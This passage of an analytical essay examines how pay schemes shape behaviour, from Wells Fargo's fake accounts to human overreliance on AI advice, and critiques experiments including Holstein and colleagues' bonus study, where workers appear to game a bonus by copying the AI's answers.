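The official evidence points more strongly to deliberate falsification. An employee who forges a signature, or replaces a customer's email address with the branch's own, must know there is something to hide. Most of the dismissed staff admitted what they had done. The law firm's review of 1,341 investigation records found that staff often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. Staff had an obvious reason to blame their bosses, and the sample was not random, but witness statements and internal emails were largely consistent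 with their accounts.

Surrogation does not fit Tolstedt, the head of the division, very well either, because she and others there seem to have seen the gap between the measure and the goal. In 2004 she wrote to a colleague that a bank that rewarded its sales force on sales per day alone was "asking for trouble". In 2015 her division developed a figure that counted only products customers had used, and found that as many as a tenth of the products in the published figure had been idle for a year. It never released the new figure, partly because she and others feared that investors would ask about past sales.

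Surrogation is more plausible for some of the people in between. Managers taught one another to present a debit card as something that came with an account, and they carried the habit from branch to branch. A new banker who learned the job this way may have believed that more products meant better service. The chief executive, John Stumpf, had championed cross-selling for years and, according to Wells Fargo's directors, refused to believe that anything was seriously wrong with it. That could be surrogation or wishful thinking.

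The records can't show whether staff stopped wanting to serve customers well, because nobody had measured their motivation beforehand. Staff turnover was also at least 30 per cent a year from 2011 to 2015, so if branch staff as a group came to care less about customers, it may be because the people who cared had left.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Checking more records makes forging signatures riskier, but it does little about a banker who sincerely believes that every customer benefits from a fourth account, because the customers agreed to the accounts and the paperwork is accurate. That banker needs to see that customers don't use the accounts. More checking is also unlikely to restore anyone's lost interest in the job, and employees may see it as another sign that only the numbers count.

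Wells Fargo would have benefited from better audits. The OCC (2016), which supervises national banks, found that the bank's auditors had never examined sales practices across the whole company. But for years the bank had been catching and dismissing about 1 per cent of the division's staff annually for breaking sales rules. Stumpf and Tolstedt took this as proof that the other 99 per cent were behaving well. The people who replaced the dismissed staff faced the same targets, so even deliberate misconduct can be mainly the fault of whoever set the target.

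The share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, then rose above 95 per cent by 2016. The bank began moderating its targets and policing sales harder in 2013, so these figures cannot show which change helped more. It abolished product sales targets for its branches in 2016.

An employer unsure whether its staff are gaming on purpose could ask them, anonymously, about a made-up case in which the measure and the goal conflict. Staff who game on purpose will usually know which choice is better for the customer, while those who have lost sight of the goal will choose whatever raises the measure and explain why it is good service.

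## Why does pay for correct answers leave people relying too much on AI advice?

Suppose an insurer gives its clerks an AI system that recommends paying or refusing each claim, and pays the clerks for each correct decision. This is much closer to paying for the goal than counting absences was. The clerks will still accept some recommendations they could have improved on, because checking a claim takes work and accepting a recommendation takes almost none.

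### When it pays to accept worse advice

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, treated the use of AI advice as a choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the case alone. Holstein and colleagues built on that framework to study pay. Their worker earns γ for a right final answer and pays β for a wrong one, and the effort of solving the case alone counts as a loss of λ. P_AI is the chance that the AI's answer is right, and P_H is the chance that the worker would be right alone.

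A worker who accepts the advice can expect to earn P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β. One who solves the case can expect P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ. Accepting is at least as good whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is how much accuracy the worker will give up to avoid the work. It equals the effort cost divided by what the worker gains from being right instead of wrong.

Suppose a worker earns 6p for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and finds solving a case as unpleasant as losing 1.2p. Avoiding that effort is worth 20 percentage points of accuracy (1.2 divided by 6), so a worker who would be right 75 per cent of the time alone accepts advice that is right only 55 per cent of the time. At that level, solving the case and accepting the advice are each worth 3.3p. The 6p was the pay of the no-bonus group in Holstein and colleagues' image experiment. The 1.2p is invented, since they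 did not measure how unpleasant workers found the effort.

| Pay for a right answer | Accuracy the worker will give up | Least accurate advice the worker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3p | 40 points | 35% |
| 6p | 20 points | 55% |
| 12p | 10 points | 65% |
| 24p | 5 points | 70% |
| 60p | 2 points | 73% |

Doubling the pay halves the gap, so in this model pay for correct answers reduces overreliance but cannot remove it as long as workers would rather avoid effort. A penalty has the same effect as a reward, so earning 6p for a right answer and losing 6p for a wrong one is equivalent to the 12p row. A worker on a flat salary who didn't care about being right would accept all of the AI's advice.

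The rule also implies that, at 6p, this worker relies too much on the advice only when it is right between 55 and 75 per cent of the time. Below that range the worker rejects the advice, and above it the advice is more accurate than the worker's own judgment. This assumes that the worker knows both probabilities and cares only about money and effort.

### Is it a misalignment?

Holstein and colleagues call this gap a structural misalignment because it would exist even if workers were perfectly rational and fully informed. The description fits if the employer cares only about accuracy. But the worker's effort matters too, and an arrangement that saves effort while losing a little accuracy may be the best one available.

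Bansal and colleagues subtracted the worker's effort from the team's payoff, so the best rule for the worker is also the best rule for the team. In one of their examples, a right answer adds 1 to the payoff, a wrong one subtracts 1, solving a case subtracts 0.5, and the worker is never wrong. That worker should still accept any advice that is right at least 75 per cent of the time. This is overreliance by the usual definition, since the worker's own judgment is more accurate, yet the team gains from it.

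Whether deferring to the AI harms an employer depends on how much a right answer is worth to the employer. Suppose the advice is right 60 per cent of the time, and a worker paid 6p per right answer would be right 75 per cent of the time without it. Solving the case would raise the worker's expected pay by 0.9p, which is less than the 1.2p of effort it takes, so the worker accepts the advice. If a right answer is worth 60p to the employer, the 15 points of accuracy lost are worth 9p, far more than the 1.2p of effort saved. If a right answer is worth 6p, the same as the worker's pay for it, the employer loses nothing. If it is worth 7p, the employer loses 0.15p but the worker is 0.3p better off, so together they still gain.

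Many employers are probably closer to the 60p case. A missed tumour harms a hospital and its patient far more than any fee for reading a scan would reflect. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in work such as medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make it harder to put effort into each case and pay may not reflect the value of an independent judgment. They accept that people in lower-stakes work may reasonably prefer to think less. The term "misalignment" therefore fits when pay is well below the value of accuracy, but not merely because thinking takes effort.

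An employer could close the gap by paying the full value of a right answer, but that becomes very expensive when the AI is nearly always right.

### Paying someone to catch rare errors

Many people who oversee AI systems look at the AI's output and decide how carefully to check it, rather than choosing between accepting it and starting from scratch. Yin, Su and Li (2026) modelled this kind of work in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker's chance of finding and correcting a given error rises with the worker's effort e, which is between 0 and 1.

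In the simplest version of the model, a worker who puts in effort e catches an AI error with probability e, at an effort cost of e²/2 dollars. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the employer pays R for each correct output, the worker expects to net R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2. Extra effort raises expected pay at a rate of Rp and the effort cost at a rate of e, so the worker stops at e = Rp. To get the worker to catch half of the AI's errors, the employer must set R at 0.5/p.

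| AI's error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay per output | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | 5 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | 0.5 |

The worker's effort costs 12.5 cents per output in every row. Nearly all the pay goes to outputs that would have been correct without checking, because the employer cannot tell which correct outputs the worker had to fix.

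Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they argue that even when a person and an AI would get the best results by working together, rational managers may limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

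An employer who pays workers for correct outputs can be better off with a less accurate AI. Suppose each uncorrected error costs the employer $5,000, and workers need no pay to pass on the AI's outputs unchecked. If the AI has an error rate of 1 per cent, unchecked outputs cost the employer an average of $50 each, while paying for perfect checking costs $100 per output, so the employer chooses not to pay for checking. If the error rate is 10 per cent, a reward of $10 is enough to get perfect checking, and the total cost is $10 per output. The employer therefore does better with the AI that makes ten times as many mistakes. Perfect checking of the more accurate AI would take only 50 cents' worth of effort per output, but no reward per correct output can secure it at that price.

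Yin and colleagues proved that this problem extends beyond a simple reward per correct output. If pay is any linear function of which outputs are correct, and the worker does not mind risk, the average pay needed to sustain a given effort is at least C/p, where C depends on the effort. Random spot checks do not reduce the average pay, because an employer that checks one output in ten must offer ten times the reward for each correct output it checks.

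The second theorem covers every rule in which pay depends only on accuracy and never falls when more outputs are right, including thresholds, nonlinear bonuses and comparisons with other workers. The required pay still grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, but the lower bound on that pay is much smaller than in the first theorem. For a worker who does not mind risk, the bound is proportional to log(1/p), which only doubles when the error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent.

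A nonlinear rule, such as paying by the batch, can save a lot of money. Suppose the employer pays about $82 for each error-free batch of 100 outputs and nothing for other batches. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a worker who chooses one level of care for the whole batch would again catch half the errors, at an average cost of about 50 cents per output instead of $49.75. The worker would also lose the bonus on 39 per cent of batches, which many people would find hard to accept. If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the bonus has to rise to about $525 and the average cost rises to $5 per output, so paying by the batch reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

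The result also depends on the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. If the employer could pay 37.5 cents for each output and fine the worker $50 for each missed error, the worker would catch half the errors at an error rate of 1 per cent. After fines, the employer would pay an average of 12.5 cents per output, which exactly equals the effort cost. But one fine would cancel the pay for 133 outputs. Few people would accept such a contract, and employment law often restricts such deductions.

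An employer does not always want to hold effort constant as the AI improves. If an error costs $50, the best effort level for employer and worker together is 0.5 when the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but only 0.05 when it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. In this case, checking less is a sensible response to a better AI. The paradox matters most when errors are extremely costly, or when a law requires a person to check properly no matter how rarely the AI fails.

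These results assume that workers care only about pay and effort. Yin and colleagues tested their proposals in simulations that used the same assumptions, so their work doesn't show how quickly real reviewers stop paying attention. Some people check carefully out of pride or fear of blame. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone are unlikely to sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That seems plausible, but the summary gives no figures.

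Getting people to check an AI's work costs less when they know where it is likely to fail. Suppose an AI is wrong on 1 per cent of its outputs, and all the errors fall in one recognisable tenth of them. The error rate within that tenth is 10 per cent, so a $5 reward offered only there is enough to get people to catch half the errors, at an average cost of about 48 cents per output across all outputs. Bastani and Cachon therefore recommend AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Yin and colleagues instead propose deliberately making errors more common by adding sentinel tasks, on which the AI's suggestion is wrong and the employer knows the right answer.

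In earlier related work, Bansal and colleagues tried to train AI systems to be better partners by rewarding them for the team's payoff instead of their own accuracy. The expected payoff, calculated from the systems' own confidence, rose in 10 of 12 tests, often with some loss of accuracy. But when the researchers counted right and wrong answers, the payoff fell in all eight tests on real data, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The human partners were simulated. The idea that a less accurate AI can be more useful is sound in theory, but these tests support it only weakly.

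### Three experiments that paid for accuracy

Under the acceptance rule, higher pay for accuracy should make people follow advice less. Researchers have tested this with people and found both decreases and increases.

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) found that performance-based pay increased reliance on an algorithm's advice. The researchers asked almost 1,500 people to estimate the nightly price of Airbnb flats in Vienna. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament. Participants who received advice made their own estimate first, then saw the algorithm's, and then gave a final answer.

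Both kinds of incentive made people work longer and rely more on the advice. Compared with fixed pay, individual performance pay moved people's final answers a further 14 percentage points of the way towards plain AI advice on the first flat, and about 9 points further on later ones. It also led them to spend about 15 seconds longer on the first flat, but only about 3 seconds longer on each of the last five.

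Participants were right to rely more on the algorithm, because it was much better at the task than they were. Their own guesses added very little information about the true price beyond the algorithm's estimate. Even so, incentives mostly did not reduce final errors by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because people differed so much in their first guesses and in how far they followed the advice. Telling participants that the algorithm also drew on human expertise increased reliance too, especially among those on fixed pay.

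*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reported the opposite effect. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort. More advanced models often answered most of the questions correctly, so the experiments show how people treat bad advice, not how often they would receive it.

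When people were not paid for accuracy, they rarely said "I don't know" if they had access to the AI. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36 per cent of questions without the AI and 6 per cent with it. In a later experiment, access to the AI raised people's confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, although far fewer of their answers were right.

Three of the experiments also offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining to answer. The results below are for people with access to the AI.

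| Experiment | Advice requests out of six, without and with money | Right answers, without and with money | "I don't know", without and with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Reminder before every question | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | no choice | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

Paying people for correct answers made them ask for advice less often and made them more willing to override advice that appeared automatically. The researchers did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from internet searches rather than people's own judgment.

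Most of the overreliance remained, and a wish to avoid effort cannot easily explain it. Declining to answer took no work and cost nothing, while answering paid off only for someone with at least an even chance of being right. In the experiment with reminders, paid participants with access to the AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without it. Those with access seem to have believed the AI, or disliked leaving a question blank. Larger rewards might help, but someone who overestimates the quality of the advice may keep following it at almost any rate of pay.

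An older experiment had less clear results. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a simple text classifier. They chose the reviews so that about half of the advice was wrong. One group received fixed pay. The other could lose part of a bonus for each wrong answer: 80 cents of $2 on high-stakes reviews, and 10 cents of $1 on low-stakes ones.

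People with a bonus at risk changed 16.3 per cent of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6 per cent in the fixed-pay group. They switched to good advice more often than the fixed-pay group in the high-stakes reviews, but in the low-stakes reviews they were worse at sticking to a right answer when the advice was wrong. They were not noticeably more accurate, and both groups were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

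Haduong and Smith concluded that high stakes lead people to use AI advice more appropriately. That is a generous reading of small effects among 85 people, after the researchers rejected about three quarters of submissions for inattention and similar problems. The payment rule was also flawed, because three wrong answers used up the entire high-stakes bonus and someone guessing on eight reviews would expect to get four wrong. A second experiment, with 76 people, added highlighted words to explain the advice. The benefit at high stakes was no longer statistically significant, but the harm at low stakes remained.

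### Why pay can push reliance either way

In both the Airbnb and the film experiments, pay moved people towards the more accurate choice. They made more use of the Airbnb advice, which was much better than their own guesses, and less use of the film advice, which was nearly always wrong. In the hotel experiment, right and wrong advice were about equally common and people could hardly tell them apart, so changing their minds more often did little to improve their accuracy.

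The timing of the advice may also matter. The acceptance rule describes someone who can avoid work by accepting an answer, as people could in the film experiments. In the Airbnb and hotel experiments, participants had already formed an opinion when the advice arrived, so accepting it could no longer save them that effort. Thinking harder could then mean taking the advice more seriously, which would explain why the Airbnb result does not fit the rule. The three experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the timing or the quality of the advice matters more.

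Pay does not always make people more accurate, however. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier summary of the Airbnb study by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, contrasts their findings with those of Arkes and colleagues in 1986 and Ashton in 1990. In those older experiments, financial incentives seemed to encourage people to put in unproductive effort of their own when they should have relied on a helpful decision aid.

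Overconfidence could produce that result. Suppose a worker expects to be right 80 per cent of the time but is actually right 60 per cent of the time, while the AI is right 70 per cent of the time. If a correct answer earns 6p and the effort of working it out is equivalent to a cost of 1.2p, the worker will accept any advice that is right at least 60 per cent of the time. The worker therefore accepts the AI's advice to save effort, which happens to be the right choice. If the employer triples the pay to 18p, the worker will accept only advice that is right at least 73 per cent of the time. The worker then rejects the AI's advice and puts in more effort, but is right 60 per cent of the time instead of 70.

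An employer therefore needs to know why its staff follow bad advice before it raises their pay for accuracy. Higher pay can help those who follow the advice to save effort. Those who misjudge the AI's accuracy or their own need to see how often each has been right, and higher pay may make their mistakes worse.

### How researchers pay their participants

Pay also affects what researchers can learn about overreliance. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to late 2023, in which online workers made decisions with AI. Only 52 mentioned any bonus, and only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Researchers rarely matched payments to the question they were studying, and most set the amounts by rule of thumb.

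Some findings about overreliance are hard to interpret because participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, which made accepting every answer the quickest way to get paid. A researcher might conclude that people trust AI too much, or that explanations don't help them, when the participants had no financial reason to read the explanations. The few studies in the review that deliberately varied rewards had conflicting results. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model. Kaur and colleagues point out that these studies used different tasks and measured different things.

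A bonus that discourages overreliance on AI doesn't suit every study. Kaur and colleagues reconsidered the pay in an existing trip-planning study, where participants earned £8 an hour plus 20p for each accurate answer. They thought about paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, which would have discouraged people from following it blindly. They decided against it because the study was meant to measure how much people relied on the AI, and the bonus would have changed that reliance.

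## What happens when people are paid a fixed bonus to decide without the AI?

An employer that finds it too expensive to pay more for every correct answer could pay a bonus only when someone turns down the AI's advice and answers correctly. Holstein and colleagues tested two such bonuses in the earlier image experiment. When the bonus was the same for every image, people accepted the AI's advice only about one time in eight, but they often turned it down and then gave the same answer anyway.

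### How big should the bonus be?

Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ, to the acceptance rule in the previous section. The worker earns it for a correct answer given without accepting the advice, and now accepts the advice whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β)

P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the worker are right, λ is the effort cost, and γ + β is what the worker gains from being right instead of wrong. If the bonus θ equals λ/P_H, the fraction is zero, and the worker accepts the advice only when it is at least as accurate as their own judgment. The bonus has to be larger than the effort cost because the worker receives it only when right.

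For the worker in the earlier example, whose effort cost was 1.2p, the formula gives a bonus of 1.6p on cases the worker gets right 75 per cent of the time, 2.4p on those the worker gets right half the time, and 4.8p on those the worker gets right a quarter of the time. A single bonus can suit only one of these levels of difficulty. Suppose the employer pays 6p for a right answer and sets the bonus at 2.4p for every case. On the easiest cases, the worker will reject advice that is right 80 per cent of the time, although the worker alone is right only 75 per cent of the time. On the hardest, the worker will accept advice that is right only 20 per cent of the time, although the worker alone would be right 25 per cent of the time.

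Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort and accuracy are hard to observe and differ between people and tasks, so an employer could only guess at the right bonus. The formula also assumes that a worker who turns down the AI's advice then thinks the decision through.

### Thirty images in five minutes

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research, and randomly assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Everyone had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as chair, oven and elephant.

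For each image, participants saw the AI's answer, its confidence on a four-step scale, and any bonus on offer. They could accept the answer or choose to classify the image themselves, which took them to a second screen with all 16 categories. That screen did not show the AI's answer, but participants had just seen it.

The researchers picked 30 images so that the AI and unaided people would each be right about half the time overall. On ten of them the AI was right and people were usually wrong, and on another ten people were usually right and the AI was wrong. On the remaining ten, the two did about equally well or equally badly.

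| Pay for a right answer | Accepted from the AI | "Solved", AI confidence low | "Solved", AI confidence high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p | 6p |
| Static bonus | 3p | 6p | 6p |
| Dynamic bonus | 3p | 9p | 3p |

Half the images fell into the low-confidence group, so every scheme paid at most £1.80, on top of £1 for taking part. Wrong answers earned nothing. To keep the maximum equal, the researchers halved the pay in the two bonus groups for accepting correct advice. Any fall in acceptance could therefore come from that cut as well as from the bonus.

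| Result | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's advice | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose "solve" but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Answers that were right | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Acceptance fell steeply in both bonus groups, while accuracy moved by about one percentage point in either direction. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished reverses the ranking of the two bonuses. The static group got about 17 images right in the five minutes, the no-bonus group about 16 and the dynamic group about 15. An employer with a long queue of cases might therefore prefer the static bonus, though the difference in images finished was statistically clear only between the two bonus groups.

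Participants also rated how mentally demanding the task was. The average was about 4.2 points in the no-bonus group, 0.4 points higher with the dynamic bonus and only 0.02 points higher with the static one. People in the static group chose to solve most of the images themselves, yet they reported about as much effort as the no-bonus group and finished at least as many images. That would be surprising if they had really been working out the answers. Holstein and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the dynamic group's slower pace to the extra mental load, but the margin of error is so wide that the true share could be almost anything.

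### Less acceptance, more of the AI's answers

The results look stranger when broken down by who was better at each kind of image.

| Kind of image | Result | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than people | Advice accepted | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| | Answers right | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better than AI | Advice accepted | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
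| | Answers right | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| About equal | Advice accepted | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| | Answers right | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

Without a bonus, people already used the advice fairly sensibly, accepting it far more often on images where the AI was better than they were. The static bonus reduced acceptance by 44 points on those images, but by only 7 points on images where people were better and overreliance was the danger. The dynamic bonus had the same flaw, reducing acceptance by 21 points where the AI was better and 9 points where people were.

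People's accuracy on the first kind of image rose, though it should have dropped if they had truly solved these images alone, because most people get them wrong without help. The AI was right on all ten, so every accepted answer was correct, and subtracting those answers gives the accuracy of the rest. About 30 per cent of the answers people gave after choosing "solve" were right in the no-bonus group, compared with about 77 per cent with the static bonus and 73 per cent with the dynamic one. Holstein and colleagues don't report this calculation, and it is approximate because it combines separately weighted averages. Still, people seem unlikely to have done so well without using the advice they had just turned down.

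Recorded acceptance is therefore a poor measure of how much people relied on the AI. In both bonus groups, acceptance went down on these ten images, but the share of final answers that agreed with the AI's went up. An employer who wanted these decisions as a check on the AI would conclude from the log that staff had independently confirmed its answers, when many had probably just repeated them.

### What copying pays

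The static bonus rewarded people for choosing "solve" and then entering the AI's answer. Accepting the AI's advice earned 3p if it was right, for an expected payment of 3p × P_AI. Copying the AI's answer under "solve" took one extra click and doubled the expected payment to 6p × P_AI. The rules allowed this because a correct answer earned the bonus even if it matched the AI's.

The payoffs below follow from the pay rules but are not in the paper. They are based on the assumptions that a person working alone is right half the time at an effort cost of 1.2p, and that copying takes no effort. The AI is right 75 per cent of the time when its confidence is high and 25 per cent when it is low, which is about what the researchers aimed for.

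| Image and scheme | Accept | "Solve" and copy | "Solve" and think |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, no bonus | 4.5p | 4.5p | 1.8p |
| High confidence, static bonus | 2.25p | 4.5p | 1.8p |
| High confidence, dynamic scheme | 2.25p | 2.25p | 0.3p |
| Low confidence, no bonus | 1.5p | 1.5p | 1.8p |
| Low confidence, static bonus | 0.75p | 1.5p | 1.8p |
| Low confidence, dynamic scheme | 0.75p | 2.25p | 3.3p |

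For anyone willing to copy the AI's answer, the static bonus gives no more reason to think than the no-bonus scheme does. Under both, the best plan is to use the AI's answer when its confidence is high and to think when it is low, and thinking is better than using the AI's answer by the same 0.3p. The only difference is that under the static bonus it pays to press "solve" every time. In theory, the bonus could eliminate recorded acceptance without changing any answers. The results came fairly close to this, with a large fall in acceptance and almost no change in accuracy.

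Under the dynamic bonus, copying pays 9p × P_AI on a low-confidence image, but the AI is usually wrong there, so thinking pays about a penny more. Someone who found thinking as unpleasant as losing 2p would copy under the static bonus and think under the dynamic one. On a low-confidence image, copying still pays three times as much as accepting, even though thinking is better still for most people, so Holstein and colleagues are not quite right that copying "provided no advantage" in the dynamic group. Its advantage over accepting may help explain why almost a third of the dynamic group's answers were recorded as matching the AI's after a choice to "solve".

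Refusing the bonus whenever an answer matches the AI's would stop copying, but people who thought carefully and agreed with correct advice would lose money. They would also have a reason to look for cases where they could disagree.

For a copier, the dynamic scheme amounts to 9p for any right answer on a low-confidence image and 3p for any right answer elsewhere. An employer could pay those amounts directly and ignore which button people pressed. Holstein and colleagues had no group paid this way, so their experiment can't show whether rewarding independence adds anything to paying more for accuracy where the AI is unsure. Marcoccia and colleagues gave people mostly wrong advice about films and found that paying for accuracy alone made them override it more often. The money had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of people without the AI, which suggests it helped by making people less willing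 to follow bad advice, not by improving their own answers.

### The 20-second assumption

Holstein and colleagues chose the static bonus so that two simple strategies would pay the same on average, rather than setting it with θ = λ/P_H. A person who accepted all 30 suggestions would be right on 15 and earn 45p at 3p each. The researchers assumed that solving an image takes 20 seconds, so someone who solved each image without the AI would finish 15 in five minutes and get 7.5 right. That person would need 6p per right answer to earn the same 45p, so the bonus is 3p on top of the usual 3p.

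The calculation leaves out copying the AI every time. A person who pressed "solve" and repeated the AI's answer on all 30 images would also be right on 15, but would earn 6p for each correct answer, or 90p in total. Copying takes one extra click per image, and the time limit is ten seconds per image.

Participants also worked much faster than the researchers assumed. The static group finished almost 27 images on average and chose "solve" on most of them. Even if accepting advice took no time, they spent at most about 14 seconds on each image where they chose "solve". Repeating the researchers' calculation with 14 seconds gives a reward of about 4.3p and a bonus of about 1.7p. The 3p bonus was therefore probably too large, though perhaps by less than this suggests, because copying is quick and genuine solving may have taken longer.

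A smaller bonus would have weakened the incentive to copy but not removed it. With a bonus of 1.7p, copying advice that is right 75 per cent of the time still pays about 1.3p more than accepting it.

### Are the accuracy differences real?

Holstein and colleagues conclude that the static bonus lowered accuracy and the dynamic bonus raised it. Both differences are about one percentage point, and they report both as highly significant, with *t* values of 6.0 and 5.0. A *t* value is a difference divided by the error expected from chance, and researchers usually want at least 2.

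The reported effect sizes imply much weaker evidence. An effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals vary. With 60 people in each group, *t* is about 5.5 times *d*, so the accuracy effect sizes of about 0.1 give a *t* of about 0.5. The dynamic group's gain of 1 percentage point has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a small loss.

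The published *t* values would make sense if each group had contained about 7,000 people, but there were only about 1,500 observations per group, even counting every image separately. The most likely explanation is that the test treated the sum of the participants' weights as the number of people. Holstein and colleagues reasonably gave more weight to participants whose results were statistically more precise, and the weights in each group add up to roughly 7,000.

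The same problem affects what Holstein and colleagues call their core empirical contribution, the dynamic group's gain of about 7 points on images where people do better than the AI. Employers would want this gain most, and it is larger than the others, but its effect size of 0.25 implies a *t* of only about 1.4. The result is promising but needs a bigger experiment.

By contrast, chance cannot plausibly explain the falls in recorded acceptance. The effect sizes are 1.6 for the static bonus and 1.3 for the dynamic one, so even with 60 people a group the *t* values are about 9 and 7. The dynamic group also clearly noticed which images carried a bonus, accepting the advice on 10 per cent of those images and 45 per cent of the others.

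### Averages that don't add up

The fall in acceptance is more certain than its size. In the static group, overall acceptance was 13.0 per cent, but an ordinary average of the rates for the three kinds of image (15.4, 17.7 and 29.7 per cent) could not be below 15.4 per cent.

The weighting can produce this result because it gives the most influence to people who accepted nearly all or nearly none of the advice. Suppose two people see 30 images each, and one accepts the advice 15 times and the other once. Their simple average acceptance rate is 27 per cent. The weighting formula counts the second person almost eight times as much as the first, which lowers the average to 9 per cent. Holstein and colleagues capped the most extreme weights, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The static group probably had many people who almost never accepted the advice, so the weighting would have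 lowered its average the most.

Each kind of image made up a third of the total, so averaging the three figures gives a rough alternative estimate of acceptance. By that estimate, both bonuses still lowered acceptance substantially, from 48 per cent without a bonus to 21 per cent with the static bonus and 33 per cent with the dynamic one.

Accuracy changes more. Averaged in the same way, it is 64.2 per cent without a bonus, 64.1 per cent with the static bonus and 68.1 per cent with the dynamic one. The harm from the static bonus almost disappears, while the gain from the dynamic bonus grows from 1 point to about 4. Splitting the same answers by whether a bonus was available gives a gain of only about 1.2 points. These estimates depend too much on the averaging method to rank pay schemes reliably.

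Holstein and colleagues argue that the dynamic bonus worked by directing effort to the right images, because accuracy rose significantly only on images with a bonus. But the rise was 1.3 points on those images and 1.0 point on the others, and a difference of 0.3 points is far too small to show that targeting was responsible.

The true effect on accuracy may well be small. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a test of a bonus for accurate ratings, with and without AI assistance. Unassisted raters were right 67.3 per cent of the time without the bonus and 68.9 per cent with it. For raters who had an AI system's search results and evidence, the figures were 73.3 and 72.4 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test is only loosely comparable to the image experiment, because the ratings bonus rewarded accuracy however people reached it, and the assisted raters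 with a bonus did their work a week later than those without.

### Copying or honest agreement?

A person who thinks independently will often reach the same answer as the AI. If a photograph plainly shows an elephant and the AI has identified an elephant, a matching answer is no sign of copying. Such matches also make the comparison between groups unfair. Without a bonus, people had little reason to choose "solve" unless they doubted the AI's advice, so their answers would seldom match it. With a static bonus, they chose "solve" on easy photographs too, so independent matches would have become more common.

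The participants' comments are mixed. One participant, describing images on which the AI had the right answer, wrote, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus." That person was clearly responding to the money, though the comment doesn't show whether they looked at the image again. Another described taking the bonus "If I was pretty sure and the AI backed it up", which sounds more like honest agreement. Holstein and colleagues present both as evidence of gaming.

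The paper also doesn't specify whether the 45.4 per cent is a share of all images or only of those on which people chose "solve". If it is a share of all images, dividing each group's figure by the share of images it chose to "solve" gives about 52 per cent for the static group and 35 per cent for the no-bonus group, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 17.

A rough estimate suggests that honest agreement cannot explain all of the static group's matches with the AI. If unaided people get three quarters of the easier images right and one quarter of the harder ones, which fits their overall accuracy of about half, they would agree with the AI's correct answers on about 21 per cent of all 30 images and occasionally share its mistakes. The static group's matching rate was more than twice that. The difference between the static and dynamic groups is also large enough to take seriously, with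 an effect size of 0.75 and an implied *t* of about 4.

In some of the remaining matches, the AI's answer may have influenced what people saw without their deliberately copying it. A person who has just read "bear" may see a bear in a blurred photograph that would otherwise have looked like a dog, and sincerely believe they solved it themselves.

The original image data, which are public, could provide a better estimate. For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected 28,997 answers from 145 people who identified these kinds of distorted images without advice. At least six people answered each version of each image. Anyone who knew which 30 images Holstein and colleagues had used could count how often the unaided answers to those images matched the AI's. There would be at least 180 such answers, so chance error on the average would be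 only about 3 points.

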